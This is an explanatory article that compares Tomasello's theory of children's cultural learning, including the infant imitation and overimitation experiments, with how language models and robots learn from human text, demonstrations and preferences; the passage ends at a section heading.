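# Cultural Learning in Children and Machine Learning from Human Data

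## Learning through other people and learning from their data

In developmental psychology, cultural learning means acquiring skills, words and customs by taking the point of view of someone who already has them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues set out the idea in 1993 to explain how children come to share the knowledge of the adults around them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also learn much of what they can do from people, but they learn it from data. Engineers fit a model to a very large record of what people have written, done or approved of. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to compare the two kinds of learning, partly to find out why children need so little data, and partly to see whether machines could learn skills and customs the way children do.

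A child of about a year old watches her mother stab a piece of potato with a fork and lift it to her mouth. The child has to work out which details, such as the stab, the angle of the wrist or the choice of hand, are part of eating with a fork and which are incidental to this mouthful. She can do so if she understands what her mother is trying to do. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, is trained on recipes, etiquette columns, novels and product reviews, without observing anyone eat. After training on enough of this text, it can generate instructions for holding a fork. Robots can also learn movements from recorded data. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes RT-2, a robot-control model trained on a mix of human demonstrations and question-and-answer material from the web.

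### From another person, or through her

Both the child and the model are doing social learning, which is any learning influenced by another individual's behaviour or by the products of that behaviour, such as a recipe. Hillier and colleagues therefore count much of AI research as social learning, including work by researchers who would not describe it that way.

Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) argued in *Cultural learning* that social learning was too broad a category to explain what is unusual about human beings. A chimpanzee mother who cracks nuts leaves behind a stone hammer and an open shell, which draw her infant's attention to the right spot. The infant may then discover how to crack nuts through its own trials, without learning its mother's method from her. A human adult who hands a toddler an object and lets her explore it likewise gives her only a chance to learn on her own.

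In cultural learning, the learner tries to see the situation as the other person sees it. "Cultural Learning" describes this as learning "not from another, but through another". Suppose a child watches her mother eat with a fork. If she attends only to the result, she may scoop with the fork where everyone else stabs. If she attends only to the movement, she may copy her mother's flourish and miss the food. The difference is clearer with words. A child could discover alone that prongs hold a potato, but not that English speakers call the object a fork, because the link between the word and the object is a convention. To learn the word, she has to see what people mean when they say it.

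The second half of the definition is harder to test. The learner's memory of the skill must itself be social, in that it includes something of the other person's point of view and continues to guide her by it after that person has left. Tomasello and colleagues admitted that the form of such a memory was a matter of speculation, and they offered a hypothesis about when children form one, "for which we have no evidence at this time". Their case for perspective-taking therefore rests on behaviour. Infants begin to follow an adult's gaze, and to check an adult's face for a reaction to something strange, at about the age when they begin to copy new actions. Machines will also have to be tested through their behaviour, because the definition alone cannot settle whether a model learns through people. It would help to have a task on which a learner who takes the other's perspective behaves differently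 from one who does not.

### Three forms and an amendment

Tomasello and colleagues divided cultural learning into three forms and argued that they appear in a fixed order, because each requires a richer understanding of other people than the one before.

Imitative learning begins at about nine months. The infant copies an intentional action as a whole, both its means and its goal, which requires treating the other person as someone who perceives and wants things. Instructed learning begins at about four years and means learning what another person intends one to learn. The child takes in an adult's guidance and later uses it to direct herself, for instance by telling herself to look for the corner piece of a puzzle. Children also come to understand at about four that someone else can hold a false belief. "Cultural Learning" connects the two developments, arguing that a child cannot compare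 a teacher's understanding with her own until she knows that they can differ.

In collaborative learning, which begins at about six, equal partners build an understanding or a rule together. In the standard example, two children both believe that pouring water into a narrower beaker changes how much water there is. One points out that the water now stands higher, the other that the column is thinner, and together they work out a principle that neither held before. To do this, each child has to follow what the other thinks of her thinking.

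The evidence for this order was mostly that new kinds of learning appeared at about the same ages as new kinds of social understanding. That fits the theory but does not rule out others, and the authors knew of no study that established the earliest age for collaborative learning. They thought cultural learning probably makes up only a small minority of a child's learning experiences, but considered it important because of what children learn through it, above all language and the skills that adults deliberately teach. They also thought its accuracy makes cumulative culture possible, in which improvements build up over generations.

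Two decades later, Tomasello (2016) revised the theory in one major respect. In *Cultural Learning Redux*, he conceded that the original version had treated children as individuals looking for more effective ways to do things, and had neglected the pressure that groups put on them. Children grow up among norms, standards that members of a group treat as binding and enforce on one another, and they are disposed to follow them. Tomasello argued that this changes all three forms of cultural learning. Children copy steps that contribute nothing to the result, in order to be like the people around them. They take a lesson as a statement of how "we" do things rather than as one adult's opinion. They also believe that newcomers must follow the rules they make up with their peers. Tomasello cites preschool children who did this, which suggests that the original age of six was too late for at least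 some collaborative learning. He attributes all of these changes to shared intentionality, the capacity and motive to form a "we" with joint goals, joint attention and individual roles.

The amendment adds a separate question to the comparison between children and machines, which is whether a learner understands that some ways of doing things are obligatory. A learner could be excellent at picking up useful techniques from people without understanding this.

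### How a language model learns from people

Developers train a language model in stages, and the stages differ in what they take from people.

The first is pretraining. Developers collect a large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

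loss at position t = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the text is "she speared the potato with her fork". If the model gave "fork" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that word is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the average loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents a family of open models in unusual detail, reports that this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power.

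The training objective contains no term for what the writer wanted, but a model may still learn to represent it. A person's purpose often helps to predict her next word, so a model that represents that purpose in some way will tend to have a lower loss than one that does not. Experiments are needed to find out how far models come to do this.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not always what a user needs. For example, it may follow a question with five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good answers. They train with the same loss as before, but usually count only the tokens of the answer. Roboticists use a very similar method called behavioural cloning, in which they train a system to output the action that a demonstrator took in each situation. The formula is the same, with the action in place of the next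 token and the situation in place of the earlier text. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. The K2 Team fine-tuned its largest model on about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the 15.1 trillion used in pretraining.

Preference training draws on people's judgements. In the standard procedure, as Hillier and colleagues describe it, developers start from a model that they have fine-tuned on demonstrations and ask people to compare pairs of its outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score r that fits those comparisons. The usual assumption is:

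P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Developers fit the scores by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. The reward model therefore learns to predict human judgements, much as the language model learned to predict human text. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to shift the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. They normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimising the score without limit tends to produce outputs that score well but that no person would choose. Some newer methods, such as direct preference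 optimisation, drop the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

A comparison conveys little of what the rater was thinking. Hillier and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes that 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the answer wrong, supply 35, or explain that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Preference data record which of two answers someone liked better, without the explanation. They also lose information when raters disagree, because the formula has a single score for each output and so treats all raters as one judge who is sometimes inconsistent. If half the raters prefer A on principle and the other half prefer B on principle, a child among them would notice the two groups, but the fitted scores come out about equal, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

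Some of the later training does not involve learning from people. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers let the model try many solutions and reinforce the ones that pass. The K2 Team used this general method to train separate versions of its largest model for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. People chose the tasks and arranged the scoring. But where a fixed test decides the score, the learning is individual in Tomasello's terms, because people only provide the opportunity for it, as the adult with the toy did.

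Models also learn from other models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then training one general model to match their outputs. Anything the general model learns from people in that last step reaches it through the specialists.

### How much language each receives

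Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts children's intake at between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates about 100 million words by the age of 13, within a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 350 million for the average college-age person. Together, the last two figures would imply a steep jump during the teens, which is probably partly due to different ways of counting.

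DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. At a nominal 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, roughly 250,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The ratio is roughly 500,000 with the low estimate for the child and 130,000 with the high one. Four of the K2-Horizon models received 22 trillion tokens each, but about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software, largely other language models, generated or rewrote the text. Subtracting all of them still leaves about 90,000 times the 13-year-old's total.

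These ratios overstate how much data it takes to learn a language, because a current model is also trained on program code, scientific papers and text in many languages, and nobody expects a 13-year-old to learn all that. Grammar allows a narrower comparison. *Reading Without a Reader* includes results for two small models on a test of whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. After about 300 billion tokens, the smaller model had risen from chance to 74% and the larger had reached about 80%. That amount of text is still more than two thousand times the child's 100 million words, although the models may not have needed all of it to reach these scores.

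Researchers have also tried giving models no more data than a child gets. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded with individual children between 6 and 36 months old. The models' grammar improved acceptably as the transcripts grew longer, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they gained less from extra data than models trained on synthetic text did. One plausible reason is that transcripts preserve word order but omit what everyone in the room was looking at. Synthetic text may instead spell out more facts per sentence, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

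Frank's study concerns the pace of learning as well as the volume. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and fitted a model in which children learn a word by accumulating exposures to it. An exponent, κ, describes whether each exposure contributes more as the child gets older. At κ = 1 the contribution stays the same, and the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to the child's age. The estimates for the children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a doubling of age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. When Frank trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, its exponents clustered around 1.

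The finding comes from a statistical fit to parents' reports rather than an experiment, and GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for the models of 2026. Large models can use a new word after one mention in a prompt, but Frank replies that this ability typically appears only after vastly more data than any child receives. It is less certain why children speed up. Memory and processing speed both mature in these years, which could explain some of it. Frank also suggests that children become better at working out what a speaker means, which fits the theory of cultural learning. Tomasello and colleagues had pointed out that children in their second year learn most of their verbs while an adult is telling them to do something or announcing what is about to happen. The action hasn't happened yet, so the child has to get the meaning from the adult's intention.

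If that is right, a gap in perspective-taking explains part of the gap in data between children and language models. Hillier and colleagues similarly suggest that language models need so much text because pretraining falls short of true imitation, though this remains a conjecture. Both *Reading Without a Reader* and the study of verb phrases caution against drawing strong conclusions from word counts, because a child also sees, handles and tastes the things that people talk about.

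### A provisional pairing

Hillier and colleagues sort machine methods under Tomasello's three headings. The table below mostly follows their classification, with a row added for the 2016 amendment. The pairings are provisional and rest on a resemblance between the situations in which children and machines learn. The last column gives the question that tests each pairing.

| Form of cultural learning | What the child takes from others | Nearest machine method | What needs testing |
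|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative learning (from about 9 months) | An action together with its goal | Pretraining on text; behavioural cloning | Whether the model picks up the goal or only the form |
| Instructed learning (from about 4 years) | What a teacher means her to learn | Fine-tuning on demonstrations; preference training | Whether anything of the teacher's reasons gets through |
| Collaborative learning (from about 6 years) | An understanding that neither partner had before | Joint training of several agents; groups of language-model agents | Whether the partners build something new and keep it afterwards |
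| Conformity to norms (amendment of 2016) | A standard that binds everyone in the group | Preference training | Whether the model can tell a binding rule from a popular choice |

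## Imitation: copying a movement, a result or an intention

Psychologists have devised several tasks on which an infant who understands what an adult is trying to do should behave differently from one who has only watched the adult move. These tasks rely on a distinction between three ways of copying. For example, an adult might lean forward and press a lamp with her forehead to light it. If an infant then bows her own head with no interest in the lamp, she is showing mimicry, or copying a movement without regard to its goal. If she presses the lamp with her hand, she is showing emulation, or aiming for the same result by her own means. If she presses the lamp with her head in order to light it, she is showing imitative learning, or copying both the means and the goal.

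Mimicry and imitative learning can look identical, because an infant who bows close enough to the lamp will light it whether or not she meant to. Experimenters therefore look for situations in which copying the movement, copying the result and copying the intention would each lead to different behavior.

*Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) defines a goal as a state of affairs that someone wants, such as an open box, and an intention as that goal together with the plan the person has chosen for reaching it. Someone who cuts up a box may be opening it or making kindling, depending on the goal. The manner of doing something can also be part of the goal. When somebody opens a box before a child can reach it with her new scissors, she will be pleased if she only wanted it open, but upset if she wanted to cut it open herself. Similarly, an infant who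 watches an adult press a lamp with her forehead has to work out whether using the forehead is part of the adult's goal.

### Failures and accidents

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-olds would complete an action that they had only seen fail. Meltzoff built five toys that the children could not have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart under a firm pull and a loop that could hang from a prong. Forty children were divided into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete each action three times. Another watched the adult try and fail three times, for instance by letting his hand slip off the end of the dumbbell. He gave no verbal or facial sign of disappointment. A third group saw the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting the action, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had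 20 seconds with each toy.

Children who had seen only failed attempts produced the intended action in 80% of trials, about as often as those who had seen it succeed (76%). The rates in the two control groups were 20% and 24%. Children who had seen failures took about five seconds to produce the action, compared with four for those who had seen successes, so they were not finding it through lengthy trial and error.

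A child who was only mimicking would have let her hand slip too, and one who could only emulate results she had seen would have had no result to aim at. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children of this age infer other people's goals. It is weaker evidence of imitative learning, because a child could also have passed by working out the intended result and reaching it in her own way.

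A simpler possible explanation is that seeing a loop come close to a prong draws attention to how one fits over the other, whatever the adult intended. Tomasello accepts that later experiments by Huang and colleagues showed such low-level processes may play some part. Meltzoff's second experiment tested a related possibility, that the pattern of movement alone suggests the action. Sixty more children watched either a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart or a pair of mechanical pincers slip off it in the same way. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person pulled it apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so some of the gap could reflect a general reluctance to copy machines.

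Tomasello's main reply is that children also pass versions of the test in which the shape of a toy cannot help. In one, children learned a made-up verb for an action that an adult tried and failed to perform. They couldn't have worked out the verb's meaning from the toy's parts alone, even if those parts suggested what to do with the toy.

Accidents also help separate copying a movement from copying an intention, because an accident is a complete action with a visible effect that the adult did not intend. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 20 infants a series of two-step actions that made something interesting happen. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as deliberate and "Woops!" to mark others as mistakes. The infants copied almost twice as many of the deliberate actions.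 A learner who copied every movement would have copied both kinds equally. However, "Woops!" may simply have put the infants off because they had heard it before when things went wrong.

In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello kept the movement the same but changed its apparent purpose. An adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually put it in the house without the hopping. When there was no house, they copied the hopping. With no further result visible, the hopping itself was most likely what the adult had intended.

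### The lamp and the blanket

The lamp experiment also requires the infant to consider what else the adult could have done. In a study published in 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 27 infants, all 14 months old, an adult pressing a lamp with her forehead. In one condition, the adult had a blanket loosely round her shoulders and her hands lay free on the table. In the other, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own heads on the lamp, against 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. All of the infants also used their hands. Gergely and his colleagues called this rational imitation. On their account, infants reasoned that an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some reason for it, while an adult whose hands are occupied uses her head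 only because she can't use her hands.

A small calculation shows how such reasoning could work. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities in infants. Suppose the infant starts with a probability of 0.2 that using the head is part of the point. If it is, the adult will use her head with probability 0.9, whatever her hands are doing. If it is not, she will use her head with probability 0.05 when her hands are free and 0.9 when they are occupied. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the head is part of the point, once the infant has seen the adult use it:

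hands free: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

hands occupied: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20

The adult's choice to use her head is strong evidence when her hands are free. If they are occupied, she would have used her head either way, so the infant's estimate stays at its initial 0.2.

Two groups of critics have offered explanations that involve no such reasoning. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, pointed out that an adult wrapped up to the neck in a blanket is a strange sight that may distract an infant from what she does with her head. They repeated the two original conditions with similar results and added two new ones. In the first, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, kicking a ball because she could not throw it. The infants could see that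 her hands were occupied, and the calculation above would still give 0.2, but 73% of them copied the head action. In the second, the adult's hands were free but two bright red smiley faces stood on the table, and copying fell to 53%. That drop was too small to be statistically reliable in groups of about 15, so the warm-up result is much stronger evidence against the original account.

Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed the other explanation, that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture matches the one they would need themselves. Infants lean on their hands when they bend towards the lamp, and the adult with free hands had hers on the table too. Paulus and colleagues found more copying when the adult rested her hands on the table, even with a ball under each, and less when she held them in the air. But matching posture cannot explain why infants copied the adult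 in the blanket after the warm-up, and Beisert and colleagues argue that distraction explains both sets of results.

Tomasello replies that these criticisms apply to the original lamp task, but that other experimenters have found the same pattern with different tasks. In one, an adult made an ambiguous request for an object. Children took her to mean the object on a far table when her hands were free but not when they were occupied, presumably because with free hands she could have picked up the near one herself. The children had no movement to copy, so a match in posture could not have guided them.

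Two of the original authors have since changed their account. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that the first version was close to unfalsifiable, since it treated both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They now think that infants copy an odd method when someone appears to be showing it to them. In their experiment, the adult either spoke to the infant and made eye contact or operated the lamp without acknowledging the infant. Whether the adult's hands were free affected copying only when she addressed the infant. In the calculation, being addressed would raise the starting probability that the manner matters. If that probability were 0.02 for an adult who ignores the infant, seeing the adult use her head with her hands free would raise it only to about 0.27.

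Two details of the infants' copying don't fit mimicry. Of 28 infants who used their heads, only three began with the forehead, as the adult had done. Ten used the mouth, and others used the nose or a cheek or only brought their heads close. They seem to have learned "touch it with your head" as a sub-goal and carried it out in whatever way they could. Infants also rarely copied the adult when she stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark.

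The basic effect has not always appeared. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* and found that 46% copied the head action in each condition. Only 2 of 41 children had touched the lamp with their heads without seeing a demonstration, so the children did learn something from the adult. But the adult did not say or show that she was cold, which may have made it less obvious why her hands were under the blanket.

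| Lamp experiment | Copied, adult's hands free | Copied, adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (2002) | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, new conditions | 53% (smiley faces on the table) | 73% (infants used to the blanket) |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues, no pretence of being cold | 46% | 46% |

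The lamp experiments show that infants can learn an unusual way of doing something and remember it for a week. Researchers still disagree about whether infants work out the adult's reasons, and the answer seems to depend on details such as a shiver or a glance. The experiments with failed attempts are stronger evidence that infants recognize the goal behind a movement.

### Apes raised by people

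Humans are not the only animals that copy intentions. Tomasello reports that all three kinds of test have been run with chimpanzees raised by people, and that the results were generally positive. In *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues describe a version of the lamp test in which a person operated six devices by pressing them with his forehead or foot, or by sitting on them. They concluded that these chimpanzees also took account of whether his hands were free. Beisert and colleagues suspect that distraction explains this result too, and note that other researchers have reported a similar effect in dogs.

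Chimpanzees without a human upbringing imitate less well than human-raised apes. A chimpanzee that watches someone work a lever can learn how the lever moves, and then use it without copying the person. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, removed this kind of physical information from the demonstrations, and the chimpanzees failed to copy new actions. The difference between the two groups bears on whether the capacity for imitation is inherited.

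In 2005 Tomasello and colleagues revised their theory because of the ape results. If apes understand the basics of intentional action but do not develop a culture like ours, then understanding others' intentions cannot be enough for cultural learning. They proposed that apes lack shared intentionality. A machine could likewise pass every test of goal-reading and still lack shared intentionality.

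### Cloning a demonstrator

Behavioural cloning is closer to mimicry than to imitation, although it looks more like imitation than other machine methods do. It trains a system to match the demonstrator's actions, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted. A robot trained this way on the failed attempts shown to the children in Meltzoff's study would reproduce the failure, and its gripper would slip off the dumbbell.

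Cloning works well in situations that resemble the demonstrations. The trouble is that a clone's own mistakes can take it into other situations. Let ε be the probability that it chooses a wrong action in a situation of the kind the demonstrator met, and let the task last T steps. The probability of at least one slip is then at most εT. After a slip, the clone may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its training data offer no guidance. In the worst case it does everything wrong, which costs at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two gives a bound on the expected number of mistakes:

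expected mistakes ≤ εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. This growth is called compounding error.

One remedy is to let the clone act, ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, and add her answers to the training data. If the clone's error rate is then also about ε in the situations it reaches, and it can recover from a mistake, the expected number of mistakes is roughly εT, or 0.1 in the example. The figure of 10 is an upper bound, and many clones stay far below it because small errors in their tasks still leave them in familiar situations. Most drivers, for example, have drifted slightly in their lane.

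A child who drops the loop beside the prong can recognize the mistake and correct it without an expert's help, provided she knows that the loop was supposed to end up on the prong. A clone has only the recorded actions, so if no demonstrator dropped the loop, it has no example of picking it up. Text generation carries a similar risk, because a language model trained on people's writing has to continue a long answer from its own earlier words, including any errors.

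Causal confusion is another weakness of cloning. Suppose engineers train a driving system on video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well, the system may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. It would score almost perfectly on recorded drives, but on the road it may never start to brake, because the light stays off until something presses the brake. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. The engineers have to stop the system from relying on the light, for example by hiding the dashboard or by letting the system drive while an expert corrects it. Someone who understands that drivers brake to avoid hitting people has a reason to look at the road.

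### Working backwards to the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers try to infer the demonstrator's goal from their behaviour. They look for a reward, a score for each state of the world or each action, that would make sense of that behaviour, and then train the learner to maximise it. The learner may do this by its own means, so the outcome resembles emulation. If the reward also covers the manner of acting, the outcome is closer to imitative learning.

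Many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no choice is better than another. More plausible rewards can also be hard to tell apart, since someone who walks to the kitchen every morning might want coffee, the newspaper on the table or a few minutes alone. To rule some out, engineers need further assumptions, such as a preference for simple rewards, or observations made under different conditions. If the person still goes to the kitchen after the newspaper has been moved to the hall, the newspaper was not the reason.

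The lamp calculation is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning. It has two candidate goals, a starting probability for each, and an assumption about how someone with each goal would act. The result depends heavily on that assumption. A system that assumes demonstrators almost always do what serves their goals should infer, after watching Meltzoff's adult, that he wanted his hand to slip. To recover his real goal, it needs a model of how people fail, including the fact that someone who keeps pulling at a dumbbell probably wants it to come apart. Behaviour alone cannot show how much of an action is due to the person's goals and how much to clumsiness. Children face the same ambiguity, but the extra information they get from effort, tone of voice and eye contact may make it manageable.

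In a 2023 experiment described by Hillier and colleagues, Bhoopchand and colleagues tried to build an imitator by combining separate components. They trained agents on a navigation task in which an expert showed the way and then left. Agents that had only learned to follow did well while the expert was there but failed once it had gone. The agents that kept to the demonstrated route on their own had a memory and a bias towards attending to the expert. Their training also included periods when the expert dropped out, and surroundings that changed constantly, so that memorising particular paths didn't help.

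That meets one part of Tomasello's definition of cultural learning, the lasting influence of the other person. It does not show whether the agents understood the expert's goal, because the goal of this task was to follow the route, and an agent that remembered only the path would have done just as well. A route in which the expert made an obvious wrong turn and then corrected it would have been more revealing.

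A year later, Hillier and colleagues already thought that language-model agents offered a better way to build machines that learn from others, because such agents can communicate from the start. Current language models can pick up a procedure from an example in the prompt and keep following it after the example ends, without a separate component designed for this. The objection about the route also applies to them whenever they can get the right answer by copying the example's form.

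### What pretraining copies

Hillier and colleagues describe the pretraining of language models as emulation, which they define as reproducing a demonstrator's actions and outcomes without modelling the intent behind them. True imitation, in their terms, includes the intent. For Tomasello, however, an emulator attends to the outcome and ignores the actions that produced it. By his definition, pretraining is almost the reverse of emulation, because the loss depends on the exact sequence of words and assigning probability to a perfect paraphrase does not reduce it.

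Judged by its objective, pretraining is closest to mimicry, because it rewards a model for predicting a writer's mistakes as well as the words the writer intended. If a writer meant "the" but typed "teh", the loss is lower for a model that gave "teh" a high probability. The infants in Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello's experiment, by contrast, tended to copy deliberate actions and leave out accidental ones.

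But the training objective does not determine what a model comes to represent, and a model may need some representation of the intended word to predict typing errors well. Writers also state people's purposes far more openly than behaviour reveals them. A writer will say that a man "tried" to pull the dumbbell apart, which gives the reader the intention that Meltzoff's children had to infer. A model could therefore learn a great deal about intentions from text and still be poor at inferring them from actions.

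Tests of whether models infer mental states usually use short stories in which a character holds a false belief. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that models often match or exceed people on these tests but have failed when researchers made simple changes to the stories. They therefore had people and models play games in which success depends on anticipating an opponent. In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. A computer program played the employer, adapting to what it calculated the employee would expect. To do well, the employee has to consider how her choices will affect what the employer does next.

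GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from the average for the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than people. These results are from August to October 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

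Some of the gains did not come from predicting the opponent better. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4, even though the model's predictions of the employer's moves were worse than chance. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so more frequent switching may account for part of the improvement.

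These results count against the claim that language models only reproduce surface forms. They do not show that pretraining was responsible, because GPT-5 also went through later training, including practice at reasoning. Also, no player had to learn a skill from the opponent, which is the situation that distinguishes imitative learning from mimicry. A closer counterpart to Meltzoff's experiment would show a model silent video of a person failing at an unfamiliar task, with no caption naming the goal, and then ask it to control a robot with the same objects.

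## Why children copy useless steps

Infants tend not to copy what an adult did by accident, and in some experiments they also ignore an odd method if the adult had no choice but to use it. Children of three or four, by contrast, often copy steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result. Psychologists call this overimitation, though the name is slightly misleading because these children do no more than the adult did.

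### The opaque box and the clear box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) gave chimpanzees and children two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other was clear, so its workings were visible. Each box had a hole in the top behind a bolt and a hole in the front behind a small door. The reward lay in a tube that led from the front hole. A barrier separated the top hole from the tube, so no action at the top could reach the reward.

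The demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the rod in at the front and pulled out the reward. An onlooker could not tell which steps mattered when the box was opaque, but could see the rod stop at the barrier when it was clear.

The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Each watched three demonstrations before the first turn. All of them worked with both boxes, and half started with the opaque one. Horner and Whiten measured how often the learner put the rod into the useless top hole, as a share of all insertions into either hole.

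| Median share of insertions into the useless hole | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box largely stopped using the top hole once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole, even later, when they could no longer see what the rod was doing. The children used the top hole throughout. In a pilot study, children had said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the demonstrator told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. The children were therefore not trying to please someone who was watching, at least not directly.

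The chimpanzee groups were small, with six animals for each order. Poking a stick into a hole also comes naturally to chimpanzees, so with the opaque box they may have learned only where to poke. But they tended to open the door the way they had seen, by lifting or sliding it, which suggests that they copied some of the method too. The children's behaviour is more puzzling, because other experiments show that children of this age can tell which changes to a device will affect how it works.

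### Told not to copy

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children not to copy useless steps. An experimenter tapped the side of a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He then asked the child which action he had needed to do, and praised her if she said the feather was unnecessary. After doing this with eight familiar containers, he opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object using a mixture of necessary and useless steps. He told the child she could get the toy out however she wanted, and left the room.

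The 63 children in this experiment, aged three to five, still copied the useless steps. A comparison group of 62 had the same training but never saw the demonstrator open the new objects, and few of them touched the useless parts. The odds that a child would operate the useless part were 147 times as high among those who had watched him for one object, and 22 and 5 times as high for the other two. Children who had done well in training copied as much as those who had done badly.

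The experimenter then told each child that the study was over and gave her a prize. A little later he pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the toys back, said he was in a hurry, and asked the child to check. Copying remained about as common with two of the objects and fell with the third, but not to the level of the comparison group. But *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019), reports that in a later experiment, children of similar ages switched to the efficient method when McGuigan and Robertson declared the experiment over.

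The experimenter warned 29 other children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. They copied the useless steps about as often as children who had received no warning. However, only about 15 children worked with each object, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in copying.

The children copied what the adult did to the objects but chose their own way of doing it, rather than mimicking his movements. One of the objects held a basket that the adult turned unnecessarily, using an awkward handle close to its axis. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing this, 78% used an easier grip. Infants had similarly copied the adult's touching of the lamp but used a nose or a cheek.

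### In other societies

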